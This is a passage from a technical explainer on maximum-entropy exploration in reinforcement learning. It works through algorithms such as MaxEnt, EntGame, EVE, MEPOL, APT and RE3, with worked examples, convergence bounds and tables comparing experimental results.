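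γ^t · [α · H(actions in s_t) + β · H(next state, given s_t and the action taken)].

The weight α on action entropy is positive, and β is zero or more. The paper shows that this kind of entropy is the only measure that gives more credit to rarer paths, varies smoothly and adds up over the parts of a path.

Unlike state entropy, the second term is conditioned on the current state and action, so it measures only how unpredictable the outcome is. In a deterministic world it is zero, and the agent maximizes action entropy alone. On the reset line, a maximum-occupancy agent would therefore choose actions almost at random and keep an effective number of about 4.

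The principle produces purposeful behaviour because some states are terminal. A dead agent has only one action available for ever, so its future entropy is zero. An agent that always has nine actions available has a value of α ln 9/(1 − γ), or about 22α at γ = 0.9. The best policy picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of γ/α times the value of the state it leads to, plus a bonus if β is positive. If one move leads to a life with nine actions always available and another leads to death, the agent is nearly 400 million times as likely to choose the first.

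The agent's incentive to stay alive depends on using absolute entropy. If the reward instead measures how far the policy departs from uniform choice, an agent with nine equally likely actions scores zero at every step, and so does a dead one. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that this version gives no preference for states with many available actions.

Most tests of the principle used small simulated worlds. In a grid of four rooms, each with food in one corner, the agent lost a unit of energy per step and died at zero. With β = 0, the maximum-occupancy agent visited every location unless each meal gave very little energy, and it went almost directly to food when its energy ran low. An agent rewarded for eating, with enough random actions to match the maximum-occupancy agent's survival, stayed near one food source most of the time. A random walker died before it had seen much of the grid.

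In a chase between a mouse and a cat, the maximum-occupancy mouse lured the cat around an obstacle and then ate the unguarded food. It circled the obstacle in both directions about equally often, while a mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise 90% of the time. A simulated four-legged robot, trained by soft actor-critic with the task reward set to zero, learned to walk, jump and spin, and travelled further than a robot rewarded for staying upright.

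Agents with β above zero also seek unpredictability. In one test, every action in one of the four rooms sent the agent to a random neighbouring cell. A larger β drew the agent into that room, though agents that looked far enough ahead spent less time there because they could not reliably reach food. In another test, the agent could open a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. It left the fence open about half the time at β = 0 and almost always at β = 1. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism. But the pet's position is part of the agent's state, so freeing the pet also makes the agent's transitions more random, and the β term that rewards this also explains the attraction to the noisy room.

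In the small worlds, the agents computed their best policy from known dynamics, so these results concern how an agent behaves once it understands its environment. They don't show that the principle would help an agent learn about an unfamiliar one.

### Matching the objective to the purpose

| Objective | Favoured behaviour on the reset line | Most suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward plus action entropy | Random, unless the reward is large | Learning a known task |
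| State entropy over many episodes | Always advance | Gathering varied data, or preparing a policy for unknown tasks |
| State entropy within one episode | Always advance | Searching a place with few attempts |
| Entropy of future states | Always advance | Learning from recorded steps, with varied starting states |
| Maximum occupancy | Almost random | Modelling agents that stay active and alive without a task |

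The objectives can also work together. Bolland and colleagues found that a bonus for action entropy was critical for stable learning even in agents trained for coverage. On the reset line, a small bonus reduces coverage only slightly, since an agent that advances with probability 0.99 still has an effective number of states of 96. A bonus large enough to make the agent reset one time in ten cuts that number to 26.

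The choice between maximizing entropy over many episodes and within each one depends mainly on whether pretraining is meant to produce a dataset or a policy. A recorded dataset can combine narrow episodes that together cover the whole state space. A policy that has to find a hidden reward on its first attempt needs to cover many states in each episode, which in most environments requires memory.

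## Computing a maximum-entropy policy

In the five-state world, we could find the policy with the highest state entropy using calculus, because the agent makes only two choices: A or s1, and then B or C. Larger environments need an algorithm. An obvious choice is gradient ascent, which starts from some policy and repeatedly changes its action probabilities in the direction that raises the entropy. State entropy is not concave in the policy, meaning that the average of two policies can have lower entropy than the average of their entropies. We therefore can't rely on concavity in the policy to guarantee that gradient ascent won't get stuck below the maximum. However, state entropy is concave in the state-visitation distribution, and most algorithms for the problem use this property.

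### Averaging actions and averaging runs

A state's share of the visits depends on products of action probabilities. Suppose one policy in the five-state world always goes to s1 and then to B, which gives B a share of 81%. Another always goes to A, and would choose C if it were ever in s1, so B's share is zero. If we average their action probabilities, the agent goes to s1 half the time and chooses B half the time once there, so B gets 20.25%. If the agent instead tosses a coin before each run and follows one of the two policies throughout, B gets 40.5%, halfway between 81% and zero. In the six-state example of Hazan and colleagues, averaging the action probabilities of two policies produces a policy with lower state entropy than either.

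The general formula is d = (1 − γ)(I − γP)⁻¹d₀, where I is the identity matrix and P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy. P is linear in the policy, but (I − γP)⁻¹ is not.

The problem is much easier when written in terms of d. Each state contributes −x ln x to the entropy, where x is its share, so the entropy is concave. Because the possible distributions also form a convex set, every local maximum is the global one. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) calls this hidden convexity, and uses the same change of variables for reward problems with an entropy bonus and for imitating an expert's behaviour.

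If the environment is small and its transition probabilities are known, a standard convex solver can therefore find the best distribution directly, with one variable for each state-action pair and one flow constraint for each state. Hazan and colleagues wanted a method that would also work with unknown transitions and too many states to list. In such environments, policies are usually neural networks, which makes the problem non-concave again.

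Gradient ascent on the policy may still work. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2020) proves that, under assumptions that include a smoothly varying gradient, gradient ascent reaches the global maximum of objectives like this one, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps.

### The algorithm of Hazan and colleagues

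Hazan and colleagues turn the problem into a series of ordinary reinforcement-learning tasks. They use Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe's 1956 method for maximizing a concave function over a convex set. Each step replaces the function with a linear approximation at the current point, finds the point in the set that maximizes the approximation, and moves part of the way towards it. For state entropy, the approximation is a sum over states of d(s) times a fixed number r(s). This sum is the expected reward in a task that gives a reward of r(s) for each visit to s.

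The algorithm, which later papers call MaxEnt, keeps a mixture, which is a list of policies with a weight for each. Before every run, the agent draws one policy at random according to the weights. Each round has four steps.

1. Estimate the share of visits d(s) that the current mixture gives to each state.
2. Set the reward for each state to r(s) = −ln(d(s) + σ) − d(s)/(d(s) + σ), where σ is a small positive number. Rarely visited states get high rewards.
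3. Find a policy that comes close to maximizing this reward.
4. Add the policy to the mixture with weight η, and multiply all the older weights by 1 − η.

Steps 1 and 3 rely on "oracles", subroutines assumed to be accurate to within a set error. The density oracle returns every state's share to within ε₀. The planning oracle returns a policy whose expected reward is within ε₁ of the best possible. In a small, known environment, solving a system of linear equations gives the shares, and any exact planning method gives the policy. In a large one, the planning oracle can be any deep reinforcement-learning algorithm that works well in practice, but its error then has no guaranteed bound.

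The formula in step 2 is the gradient of a smoothed entropy, −Σ d(s) ln(d(s) + σ). Without σ, the reward would be −ln d(s) − 1, which is infinite for any state that the mixture never visits. With σ, no reward exceeds −ln σ. Smoothing also limits how sharply the rewards change with the shares, which the convergence proof requires. However, the smoothed entropy can differ from the true one by up to σ times the number of states.

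### Two rounds in the five-state world

We start with the policy that always goes to A and set σ = 0.001. To keep the arithmetic short, we give the new policy weight 1/2 in round 1 and 1/3 in round 2, so the policies in the mixture always have equal weight.

| State | Share at the start | Reward in round 1 | Share after round 1 | Reward in round 2 | Share after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
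| s0 | 10% | 1.30 | 10% | 1.30 | 10% |
| s1 | 0% | 6.91 | 4.5% | 2.10 | 6% |
| A | 90% | −0.89 | 45% | −0.20 | 30% |
| B | 0% | 6.91 | 40.5% | −0.10 | 27% |
| C | 0% | 6.91 | 0% | 6.91 | 27% |
| Effective number of states | 1.38 | | 2.99 | | 4.34 |

In round 1, going to A has an expected reward of −0.67, and going through s1 to either B or C has 6.35. The planner breaks the tie arbitrarily, here in favor of B. In round 2, only C is still unvisited, so the route to C has an expected reward of 5.91, compared with 0.24 for B and −0.05 for A. The resulting mixture follows each of the three routes in a third of its runs, and its effective number of states is 4.34, close to the maximum of 4.37.

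The best policy goes to A in 28% of its runs, so the next reward favours B or C again. Suppose the planner picks B and the new policy gets weight 1/4. B's share then rises to 40.5% and the effective number falls to 4.21. A small enough step in the same direction would have raised the effective number, which is why the theory uses small steps.

Another remedy is to recalculate all the weights each time a policy joins the mixture. In the five-state world, this "fully corrective" version would reach 4.37 after round 2, by giving A a weight of 0.28 and B and C 0.36 each. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) states that this version's error shrinks by at least a fixed percentage each round if the objective is smooth and strongly curved, as smoothed entropy is. That percentage depends on the shape of the set of possible distributions and can be very small.

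In a small environment, the designers can divide d(s, a) by d(s) to get a single policy that has the same shares as the final mixture and can replace it. The mixture after round 2 becomes a policy that goes to A with probability 1/3 and otherwise chooses evenly between B and C. In a large environment, they usually cannot compute these shares, so they must store every policy. Each run follows only one of them, so the mixture's wide coverage may appear only across many runs.

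### The convergence theorem

The theorem applies to any concave score of the visitation distribution. Let B be a limit on the size of the rewards, and β a limit on how fast they change as the shares change. For a target error ε, Hazan and colleagues set η and ε₀ to 0.1ε/β and ε₁ to 0.1ε. The mixture's score is then within ε of the maximum after

T ≥ (10β/ε) · ln(10B/ε) rounds.

The proof follows the gap between the best possible score and the mixture's score. Because the score is smooth, giving weight η to a new policy raises it by at least η times the gain that the straight-line approximation predicts, minus η²β. Since the planner nearly maximizes the approximation, this predicted gain is at least as large as that of moving towards the best distribution, apart from the oracles' errors. And because the score is concave, the predicted gain of moving towards the best distribution is at least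 the whole current gap. Together these give

new gap ≤ (1 − η) · old gap + η · (2βε₀ + ε₁ + ηβ).

The gap therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − η each round, until it is about as large as the bracket. With the prescribed settings, the bracket is 0.4ε and what remains of the original gap after T rounds is at most 0.1ε.

The number of states does not appear in the theorem, but for entropy it comes back through the smoothing. To keep the smoothing error small, σ has to be ε/(20|S|), where |S| is the number of states, and this makes β equal to 40|S|/ε. The required number of rounds becomes

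T ≥ (400|S|/ε²) · ln(10 ln|S|/ε).

For five states and an error of 0.1 nats, σ is 0.001, η is 0.000005, and T is about 1,020,000. The two rounds in the table came within 0.006 nats of the maximum. The theorem covers the worst environment and the worst starting policy, so its figure of a million rounds is a poor estimate of how long a typical run will take.

Shrinking the step size over time avoids the need for such a tiny constant. *Occupation-Measure Mean-Field Control* (2026) uses the standard step size of 2/(k + 2) in round k for a related class of control problems, and proves that the error falls in proportion to 1/k.

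### When the agent does not know the transitions

If the agent has to learn the transition probabilities by acting, the useful measure of efficiency is the number of episodes it needs. Hazan and colleagues build a planner that treats a state as known once the agent has tried every action there a set number of times. The planner assumes that each unknown state gives the maximum reward, and plans in the model learned so far. The resulting policy is either nearly optimal in the real environment or likely to lead the agent to an unknown state soon. The search ends because each state becomes known after a limited number of visits. The rewards change every round but the transitions do not, so the agent can reuse its data throughout.

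The density oracle takes more work. It runs the current mixture many times and counts the visits. Its error must be of order ε²/|S|, and the number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the error, so each round takes on the order of |S|²/ε⁴ episodes. Over |S|/ε² rounds, the total is of order |S|³/ε⁶. With the printed constants, the bound for five states and an error of 0.1 exceeds 30 trillion episodes for a single estimate.

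### The first experiments

Hazan and colleagues also tested the method on three simulated control tasks: a car in a valley, a pendulum and a four-legged robot called Ant. They compared it only with an agent that acts at random. They divided the two-dimensional state spaces of the car and the pendulum into 90 and 64 grid cells, respectively, and counted visits to each cell. The planner was a simple policy-gradient method for these two tasks and soft actor-critic for Ant.

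The entropy of the agent's state visits rose over training in all three tasks, and the agent soon reached the states available to it. As the mixture grew, Ant visited more distinct positions in the same amount of time, averaged over 20 executions.

The experiments optimized an objective equivalent to the average of ln d(s) over the states, which rewards rare states more strongly than entropy does.

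The counts on Ant were also sparse. The robot's state has 29 dimensions, which the team reduced to its position and five random combinations of the other numbers. The resulting grid has about 194 million cells, but the agent recorded only 100,000 steps per round for the estimate. At least 99.9% of the cells therefore had a count of zero, whether or not the robot could reach them.

### Variations on the same step

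Collecting data does not require storing the mixture. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (2026) covers a family of coverage objectives and assumes known transitions. Its agent follows each new policy for a block of steps and adds the visits to a running record. The next reward comes from the gradient at that record, so the agent's history replaces the mixture. *Bayesian κ-Explorer for Minimax Model Estimation in MDPs* (2026) interprets a similar procedure as an approximate Frank–Wolfe step, with the gradient and the transition model both estimated from data. The goal is to learn the transition probabilities accurately, and the paper assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other.

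*Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (2025) lets N agents each add a policy in parallel. It assumes planning and density oracles like those of Hazan and colleagues, and proves a convergence rate that improves by a factor of N. None of these unconstrained methods can guarantee that the agent respects a limit on damage or cost. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) addresses this problem.

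### Fewer episodes through a prediction game

Tiapkin and colleagues greatly reduced the number of episodes that the theory requires by replacing the density oracle with a two-player game. Their objective is the sum of per-step entropies introduced earlier, taken over state-action pairs. An episode has H steps, and d_h(s, a) is the policy's distribution over these pairs at step h.

In the game, a forecaster predicts which pairs the agent will visit at each step, and a sampler chooses the agent's policy. The sampler's score is the average surprise of the visits under the forecast, summed over the steps:

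Σ d_h(s, a) · ln(1/forecast_h(s, a)).

The best forecast for a fixed policy is the policy's own distribution, and the average surprise under that forecast equals the distribution's entropy. A sampler that maximizes average surprise against the best forecaster therefore maximizes the objective.

Their algorithm, EntGame, plays this game repeatedly. The forecaster counts past visits and adds one to every count, so no pair has a forecast of zero and the entropy needs no separate smoothing. The sampler plans with ln(1/forecast) as the reward, plus a bonus for pairs whose transitions are still uncertain. The agent runs the resulting policy for one episode, and the forecaster updates its counts. After T episodes, EntGame outputs an equal mixture of the T policies. One episode per policy is enough because the forecaster needs only the average visits over all policies, and the errors of single episodes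 largely cancel out.

Tiapkin and colleagues prove that EntGame needs on the order of H⁴S²A/ε² + HSA/ε episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. A more refined bonus would save one factor of H. They also propose RegEntGame, which first explores to learn a model of the transitions and then rewards the sampler for surprising states and for action entropy. The objective is the same, because the entropy of state-action pairs is the state entropy plus the average action entropy, but the action-entropy term makes planning much less sensitive to model errors.

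The table shows the bounds for 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, without constants and logarithms. It includes Cheung's Toc-UCRL2 (2019). For the older bounds, it uses the versions that Tiapkin and colleagues converted to their setting.

| Algorithm | Bound on episodes | For ε = 0.1 | For ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt | H⁴S²A/ε³ + S³/ε⁶ | 630 million | 130 trillion |
| Toc-UCRL2 | H⁴S²A/ε² + H³S/ε³ | 55 million | 10 billion |
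| EntGame | H⁴S²A/ε² + HSA/ε | 50 million | 5 billion |
| RegEntGame | H²SA/ε² + H⁸S⁴A/ε | 1.3 trillion | 13 trillion |

RegEntGame has the best bound as ε approaches zero, but the second term is so large that, in this example, its bound is better than EntGame's only when the error is below about four millionths of a nat.

Its bound matters more for theory, because it shows that for small enough errors, finding a nearly maximum-entropy policy takes provably fewer episodes than collecting enough data to plan for every possible later reward. Any method that does the latter needs at least on the order of H³S²A/ε² episodes, which grows with the square of the number of states. Tiapkin and colleagues did not prove a lower bound for entropy maximization itself, and conjecture that the best rate is proportional to 1/ε.

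They do reach that rate for another objective, the entropy of whole trajectories. This entropy is a sum of one term per step, so ordinary step-by-step planning can maximize it. But if transitions are deterministic and the same actions are available in every state, the policy that maximizes it chooses every action with equal probability, much like soft actor-critic without a task. They compared the two objectives on a chain of 31 states where one move in ten goes the wrong way. The exact maximizer of visitation entropy spread its visits most evenly, and the maximizer of trajectory entropy behaved almost like a random agent. In this test EntGame pooled its counts over all steps, so it optimized the objective of Hazan and colleagues rather than the summed objective that its theorem covers.

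### EVE: finding the policy from an eigenvector

MaxEnt and EntGame both alternate between running policies and updating the reward. The reward depends on the visits, the visits depend on the policy, and the policy depends on the reward. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, by Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni, solves for all three at once. Their algorithm, EVE, maximizes the entropy of the long-run shares of state-action pairs, with no discounting. It assumes that

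- the transition probabilities are known,
- every action has a certain outcome,
- the agent can get from any state-action pair to any other, and its visits do not fall into a fixed cycle.

EVE begins with a prior policy, such as choosing among all actions equally. Given a reward, the agent tries to maximize that reward minus a penalty for departing from the prior. Earlier work had shown how to solve this problem with a "tilted" matrix. Each entry is the probability, under the prior, that one state-action pair follows another, multiplied by the exponential of the reward. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the solution uses two of them, u and v, which belong to the largest eigenvalue. The best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to the prior times u(s, a), and its long-run share of visits to each state-action pair is u(s, a) · v(s, a).

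To make the reward equal to the surprise of the agent's own visits, the team sets it to −ln(u · v). Substituting this into the eigenvector equations eliminates v and leaves an equation for u alone. When the penalty has weight 1, EVE solves it by repeating the update

u(s, a) ← √(F/B).

F is the average of u over the pairs that could follow (s, a), weighted by their probabilities under the prior. B is the sum of 1/u over the pairs that could lead to (s, a), each weighted by the probability that (s, a) follows it.

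On the 100-state line that resets, the agent can enter the first state from every state but each later state only from the one before it. Suppose that u starts at 1 everywhere and that the prior gives advancing and returning equal probability. After one update, u is 0.14 for both actions in the first state and 1.41 for both actions in most later states. In the next update, advancing leads to state-action pairs where u is 1.41, and returning leads to pairs where it is 0.14. The odds of advancing are the square root of the ratio of these values, 3.2, so in most states the agent now advances with probability 0.76. The update accounts for how hard each state is to reach using only the transitions, without running the agent.

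The penalty still pulls this solution towards the prior. EVE removes the pull by making the new policy the next prior and solving again. The EVE paper proves that the entropy never falls from one round to the next, and that the updates for u converge to a single solution at a steady rate. But the convergence proof first replaces the one-step transitions with transitions over m steps, where m is large enough for every pair to be reachable from every other. It then applies the result to the one-step update without separately showing that the two behave alike.

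In the experiment, the agent moves through a small grid with a cliff, and stepping off the cliff returns it to the start. EVE came close to the highest entropy possible for any distribution over state-action pairs. The baselines, which included MaxEnt and several methods that recompute the reward from the policy's visits, ended with lower entropy and needed more iterations. They also tended to oscillate, and stabilizing them required averaging successive rewards and reusing earlier value estimates. Results are averages over five starting points.

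The comparison counts updates to the value function, not experience in the environment. EVE received the full transition matrix. Without it, the agent would have to learn a model, including which state-action pairs lead into each state. An earlier paper from the same group, *EVAL* (2025), notes that it may be impossible to construct the tilted matrix without a learned model when there are too many states to list. All the tests used deterministic grids. The theory behind EVE extends to random transitions with an additional loop, but Adamczyk and colleagues did not test this extension.

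## Estimating state entropy from samples in deep agents

MaxEnt needs the share of time the agent spends in each state, and EVE needs the full transition matrix. An agent that learns from camera images or a robot's joint angles has only a list of the states it has visited, and it almost never visits exactly the same state twice. So most algorithms for such agents estimate entropy from the distances between the visited states.

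### Why counting visits fails

Suppose a robot records 10,000 positions while it moves around a room. Positions are real numbers, so in practice no two records are equal and each has a count of one. The entropy of the counts is then ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, whether the robot crossed the whole room or made tiny movements in one corner. Images cause the same problem. A greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, a common input for agents that play Atari games, has about 10^17,000 possible values.

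Dividing the space into cells makes repeat visits possible, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This is why nearly all the 194 million cells in Hazan and colleagues' Ant experiment stayed empty. Another approach trains a model of visit density and rewards the agent for reaching low-density states. *Behavior From the Void* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021) tested such a bonus on simulated robots that learn from images. After 5 million steps of pretraining, the agents learned their tasks no better than agents that started from scratch. Liu and Abbeel suspect that density is too hard to model at the pixel level.

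Entropy also changes its meaning when states are continuous. For a probability density f it becomes

H(f) = −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx.

An agent that spreads its time evenly over a corridor of length L has entropy ln L. For a 10-metre corridor, this is 2.3 nats if we measure length in metres and 6.9 nats if we measure it in centimetres. The exponential of the entropy is now an effective length, area or volume instead of an effective number of states. We can use it to rank policies that act in the same space, but it no longer gives a lower limit on the number of states the agent can reach.

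### From distances to entropy

Take n visited states in a space of p dimensions. Around state i, draw the smallest ball that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour, with radius R_i and volume V_i. The ball holds about k/n of all visits, so the density around state i is roughly

f(x_i) ≈ k / (n · V_i).

Entropy is the average surprise, −ln f. The visited states already occur in proportion to f, so a plain average over them is enough:

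H ≈ (1/n) Σ ln(n · V_i / k) + ln k − ψ(k).

The last two terms correct a bias. The size of the ball is random, and when n is large, n times the probability inside it behaves like the sum of k independent exponential variables, each with mean 1. This sum has mean k, but its logarithm has mean ψ(k), the digamma function, which is smaller than ln k. The gap is 0.58 nats for k = 1 and 0.13 for k = 4. Kozachenko and Leonenko published the nearest-neighbour estimator in 1987. Singh and colleagues showed in 2003 that the version with k neighbours becomes unbiased as the number of samples grows.

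The volume V_i is a constant times R_i^p, so

H ≈ (p/n) Σ ln R_i + terms that do not depend on where the states lie.

To raise the estimate, an agent has to increase the average logarithm of the distance R_i from each state to its k-th nearest neighbour. Each state's term in this average can serve as an intrinsic reward. Most algorithms use ln(1 + R_i), because ln R_i would be minus infinity if identical states made R_i zero.

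Suppose an agent on a line has visited the positions 0, 1, 2 and 10, and k = 1. The distances to the nearest neighbour are 1, 1, 1 and 8, so the rewards are 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 and 2.20, about three times as high for the isolated state as for each of the others. The full formula gives an entropy of 3.18 nats, which is that of a uniform distribution over an interval of length 24, although the four positions span a length of only 10. Four samples are far too few to measure the entropy, but enough to rank the states.

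### MEPOL: a gradient on the whole estimate

*Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate* (Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli, 2020) proposes MEPOL, an algorithm that uses no intrinsic reward. The agent runs its policy for a batch of fixed-length episodes, treats every visited state as a sample, and adjusts the policy by gradient ascent on the entropy estimated from those samples.

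The distances between recorded states do not change when the policy does, so MEPOL connects the two through importance weights. The weight of a state measures how much more likely a new policy would have been to reach it by the same path. It is the product, over every action on the path, of the new policy's probability for that action divided by the old policy's. The weights are then rescaled to add up to one. If W_i is the total weight of the k nearest neighbours of state i, the estimate for the new policy is

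H ≈ −Σ (W_i/k) · ln(W_i/V_i) + ln k − ψ(k).

If the new policy is the same as the old one, every weight is 1/n and the formula reduces to the one above. (The gradient that the paper prints has V_i in a place where differentiation gives 1. Software that differentiates the estimate automatically would avoid the slip.)

Mutti and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate is unbiased in the limit of many samples, for any k, but its variance grows as the new policy moves away from the one that collected the samples. If the new policy makes each action on a path 1% more likely, a state 500 steps along the path gets a raw weight of about 145. MEPOL therefore stops the gradient ascent once the estimated divergence between the old and new state distributions passes a threshold, and the agent collects new episodes.

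They compared MEPOL with MaxEnt and with random actions, using eight runs per environment. MEPOL scored much higher than MaxEnt in most environments on the nearest-neighbour entropy estimate, which it optimizes directly. To answer the objection that this estimate favours their method, they also computed entropy from visit counts on a two-dimensional grid, as Hazan and colleagues had done. The table gives those grid entropies as effective numbers of cells, assuming they are in nats.

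| Environment | MEPOL | MaxEnt | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | 74 | 29 | 7.2 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 39 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Humanoid robot | 6.8 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

These numbers may understate MaxEnt's performance. In theory, MaxEnt draws one policy from the mixture for each run, but the comparison used a new draw at every step. This amounts to averaging action probabilities and can lower entropy. But Mutti and colleagues took this procedure from the original code and report that drawing one policy per run did worse.

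The MEPOL experiments tested whether the coverage was useful on tasks that give a reward only on success, such as righting an overturned Ant or getting a Humanoid to stand up. An ordinary policy-gradient method that started from the MEPOL policy did well on all of them. The tasks were very hard to learn from scratch, both for the same method and for four others, including soft actor-critic. The pretrained policy could already right the Ant before receiving any reward. But the comparison excludes pretraining, which took 20 million steps for Ant and Humanoid, so it measures how fast a pretrained agent adapts and not the total training steps needed.

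The episode length during pretraining also matters. In a four-room grid, a policy trained on 200-step episodes learned to spread over places that are easy to reach, and its entropy dropped when it ran for longer. A Humanoid policy kept high entropy in longer episodes, probably because nothing in its environment blocks its movement.

### APT: a reward for each state

MEPOL throws its data away after each batch, which is expensive when the agent learns from images. Liu and Abbeel's method, APT (Active Pre-Training), instead keeps recent steps in a replay buffer and reuses them. It gives each state an intrinsic reward, so any reinforcement-learning algorithm that can learn from old data can maximize it. An encoder first turns each image into a short vector z, and the reward is

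r = ln(1 + the average of ‖z − z_j‖^m over the k nearest neighbours z_j),

where m is the number of dimensions of the vector. Averaging over all k neighbours gave more stable results than using the k-th alone. The exponent makes the reward very uneven, however. With 15 dimensions, a distance of 0.5 earns about 0.00003 and a distance of 2 earns 10.4. APT then divides every reward by a running average, to keep the scale steady.

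APT trains its encoder contrastively, moving the vectors of two altered copies of the same image together and the vectors of different images apart. The next section covers which differences between images such an encoder captures.

Liu and Abbeel pretrained an APT agent for 5 million steps without a task, using simulated robots and image observations. The agent then learned every test task faster than one trained from scratch with DrQ, the algorithm APT builds on. They ran three seeds per task and designed the sparse-reward tasks themselves.

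In the Atari test, agents trained for 250 million steps without rewards, then for 100,000 steps (a little under two hours of play) with the game score. The table gives results for 26 games, scaled so that random play is 0% and an expert human is 100%. SPR learns from scratch, and VISR is an earlier method that pretrains without rewards.

| Method | Steps without reward | Median score | Mean score | Games above human level |
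|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 0 | 26.8% | 35.7% | 2 |
| SPR | 0 | 41.5% | 70.4% | 7 |
| VISR | 250 million | 12.4% | 64.3% | 6 |
| APT | 250 million | 47.5% | 69.6% | 7 |
| APT, random states as neighbours | 250 million | 20.8% | 25.0% | |
| APT, fixed random encoder | 250 million | 33.2% | 41.1% | |

APT clearly improved on DrQ. But SPR, without any pretraining, came close to APT's median score and slightly beat its mean, so pretraining for 2,500 times as many steps without reward improved scores about as much as a better learning algorithm did. On two games, Asterix and Chopper Command, the pretrained agent scored below random play.

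The comparison with VISR is less certain because the paper gives VISR's mean over the 26 games as 64% in one table and 128% in another. Over all 57 Atari games, APT had the higher median (33% against 7%) and VISR the higher mean (102% against 48%). APT exceeded human level in 12 games according to the tables, but 15 according to the main text. Liu and Abbeel found that APT did better in games that are hard to explore and VISR in games with frequent rewards.

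Two smaller experiments support the idea that the entropy reward itself produced APT's results. Replacing the nearest neighbours with randomly chosen states cut the median score by more than half, as the table shows. Liu and Abbeel also trained a Ms Pacman agent that was rewarded only for staying alive. APT visited nearly 27 times as many distinct memory states of the game as this survival agent. Before any training on the score, APT reached 687 points, compared with 364 for the survival agent and 307 for random play.

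*URLB*, a benchmark also from 2021, tested methods of this kind on twelve control tasks in three domains, training every method with the same underlying algorithm. None of the methods available then could solve the benchmark.

### Rewards that shift and fade

APT's reward for a state depends on every other state in the batch, so it changes as the agent gathers data. If the agent on the line visits 10.5 after 0, 1, 2 and 10, the reward for being at 10 falls from 2.20 to 0.41 (with k = 1), and a value estimate the agent learned earlier is now wrong. Liu and Abbeel list this as an open problem for their method.

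They also prove that in a finite world the reward tends to zero as visits accumulate, because every state eventually has k identical copies in the buffer and the distance to them is zero. They consider this a useful property, since the agent stops exploring when there is nothing left to find. Their implementation weakens it in three ways:

- The agent looks for neighbours in a random batch of fixed size, which never contains many copies of the same state if the world is large.
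- In the robot experiments the buffer holds only the last 100,000 steps, so a place can become rewarding again after the agent has stayed away from it for long enough.
- Dividing by a running average scales the reward back up as it shrinks.

If the agent instead compared each state with every state it had seen in a continuous space, nearest-neighbor distances would shrink in proportion to n^(−1/p), where n is the number of states seen and p is the dimension of the space. With a hundred times as much data, they would fall by 90% in two dimensions but only by about 25% in 15.

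### RE3 and k-means: cheaper rewards

Training the encoder also makes rewards shift, because the vectors of old states change as it learns. *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (2021) introduced RE3, which uses a neural network with fixed random weights. The agent encodes each state once and stores the vector with the step in the buffer. To compute a reward, it draws a random batch and takes the logarithm of the distance from the state's vector to its k-th nearest neighbor in the batch, without training a second network. Unlike APT, RE3 mainly adds this reward to a task reward, although the paper also tests it for pretraining.

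*Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey that ran its own tests, found that RE3 needed much less data than other exploration methods on simulated walking tasks. However, replacing APT's trained encoder with a fixed random one lowered its median Atari score from 47.5% to 33.2%, still above DrQ's 26.8%.

*k-Means Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Nedergaard and Cook, 2022) avoids searching through stored states by summarizing the agent's whole history as a fixed number of cluster centres. Each new state moves its closest centre slightly towards it, and a correction term steers the clusters towards equal shares of the visits. When the shares are equal, larger clusters have lower density, and the distance from a centre to the nearest other centre gives a lower bound on its cluster's size. Adding up the logarithms of these distances gives an approximate lower bound on the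 entropy.

The reward is the increase in this sum after a visit, with square roots in place of logarithms for numerical stability. Suppose there are two centres, at 0 and 1, and the agent visits 10. If the closer centre moves a tenth of the way, to 1.9, the sum rises from 2 to 2.76 and the reward is 0.76 (ignoring the balancing correction). The undiscounted rewards over training therefore add up to the sum's total increase. An agent cannot keep getting reward by returning to the same isolated place, and a visit that pulls centres together has a negative reward.

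In five-seed experiments on simulated robots with sparse rewards, Nedergaard and Cook's method beat RE3 on the two tasks where the underlying algorithm never found a reward by itself. No method made real progress on the Humanoid. The bound also ranked distributions in the right order in up to 64 dimensions, though it converged slowly there because all the centres start at zero.

### When there is also a task

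Adding an entropy reward to a task reward can make an agent worse at the task. As the agent learns which states lead to success, it visits them more often, so the bonus for visiting them falls, while the bonus stays high across a large area of useless states. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Value-Conditional State Entropy Exploration* (Kim, Shin et al., 2023) shows this in a maze with a wall that can be crossed at only one point. An agent with the ordinary entropy bonus reached the goal several times early in training, but then went back to exploring the area in front of the wall.

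Their remedy compares each state only with states of similar value, the agent's estimate of future task reward. The distance between two states is the larger of their distance in the state space and their difference in value. Suppose the positions 0, 1, 2 and 10 have values 0, 0, 5 and 0. The nearest neighbour of position 2 is then 5 away instead of 1, so its bonus rises, while positions 0 and 1 keep theirs. The bonus approximates the average entropy of states within each level of value. For discrete states this average equals H(S) − H(V), the state entropy minus the entropy of the values, so the agent gains nothing by moving from high-value states to low-value ones just to even out its visits.

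In a small maze with a gap in a strip of lava, agents with this bonus succeeded 88.8% of the time after 100,000 steps, compared with 13.9% for agents with the ordinary bonus from RE3. In a simulated door-opening task, the success rate was 85%, compared with zero for an agent with no exploration bonus. When Kim and colleagues varied the size of the ordinary bonus, the agent ignored the task if the bonus was large and explored too little if it was small. On a walking task with frequent rewards, the ordinary bonus made learning significantly slower than no bonus at all.

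The value-conditional bonus cannot replace reward-free pretraining. Kim and colleagues note that the method behaves exactly like ordinary state-entropy exploration until the agent receives a task reward.

### Choosing the neighbours

| Method | Where the agent looks for neighbours | k |
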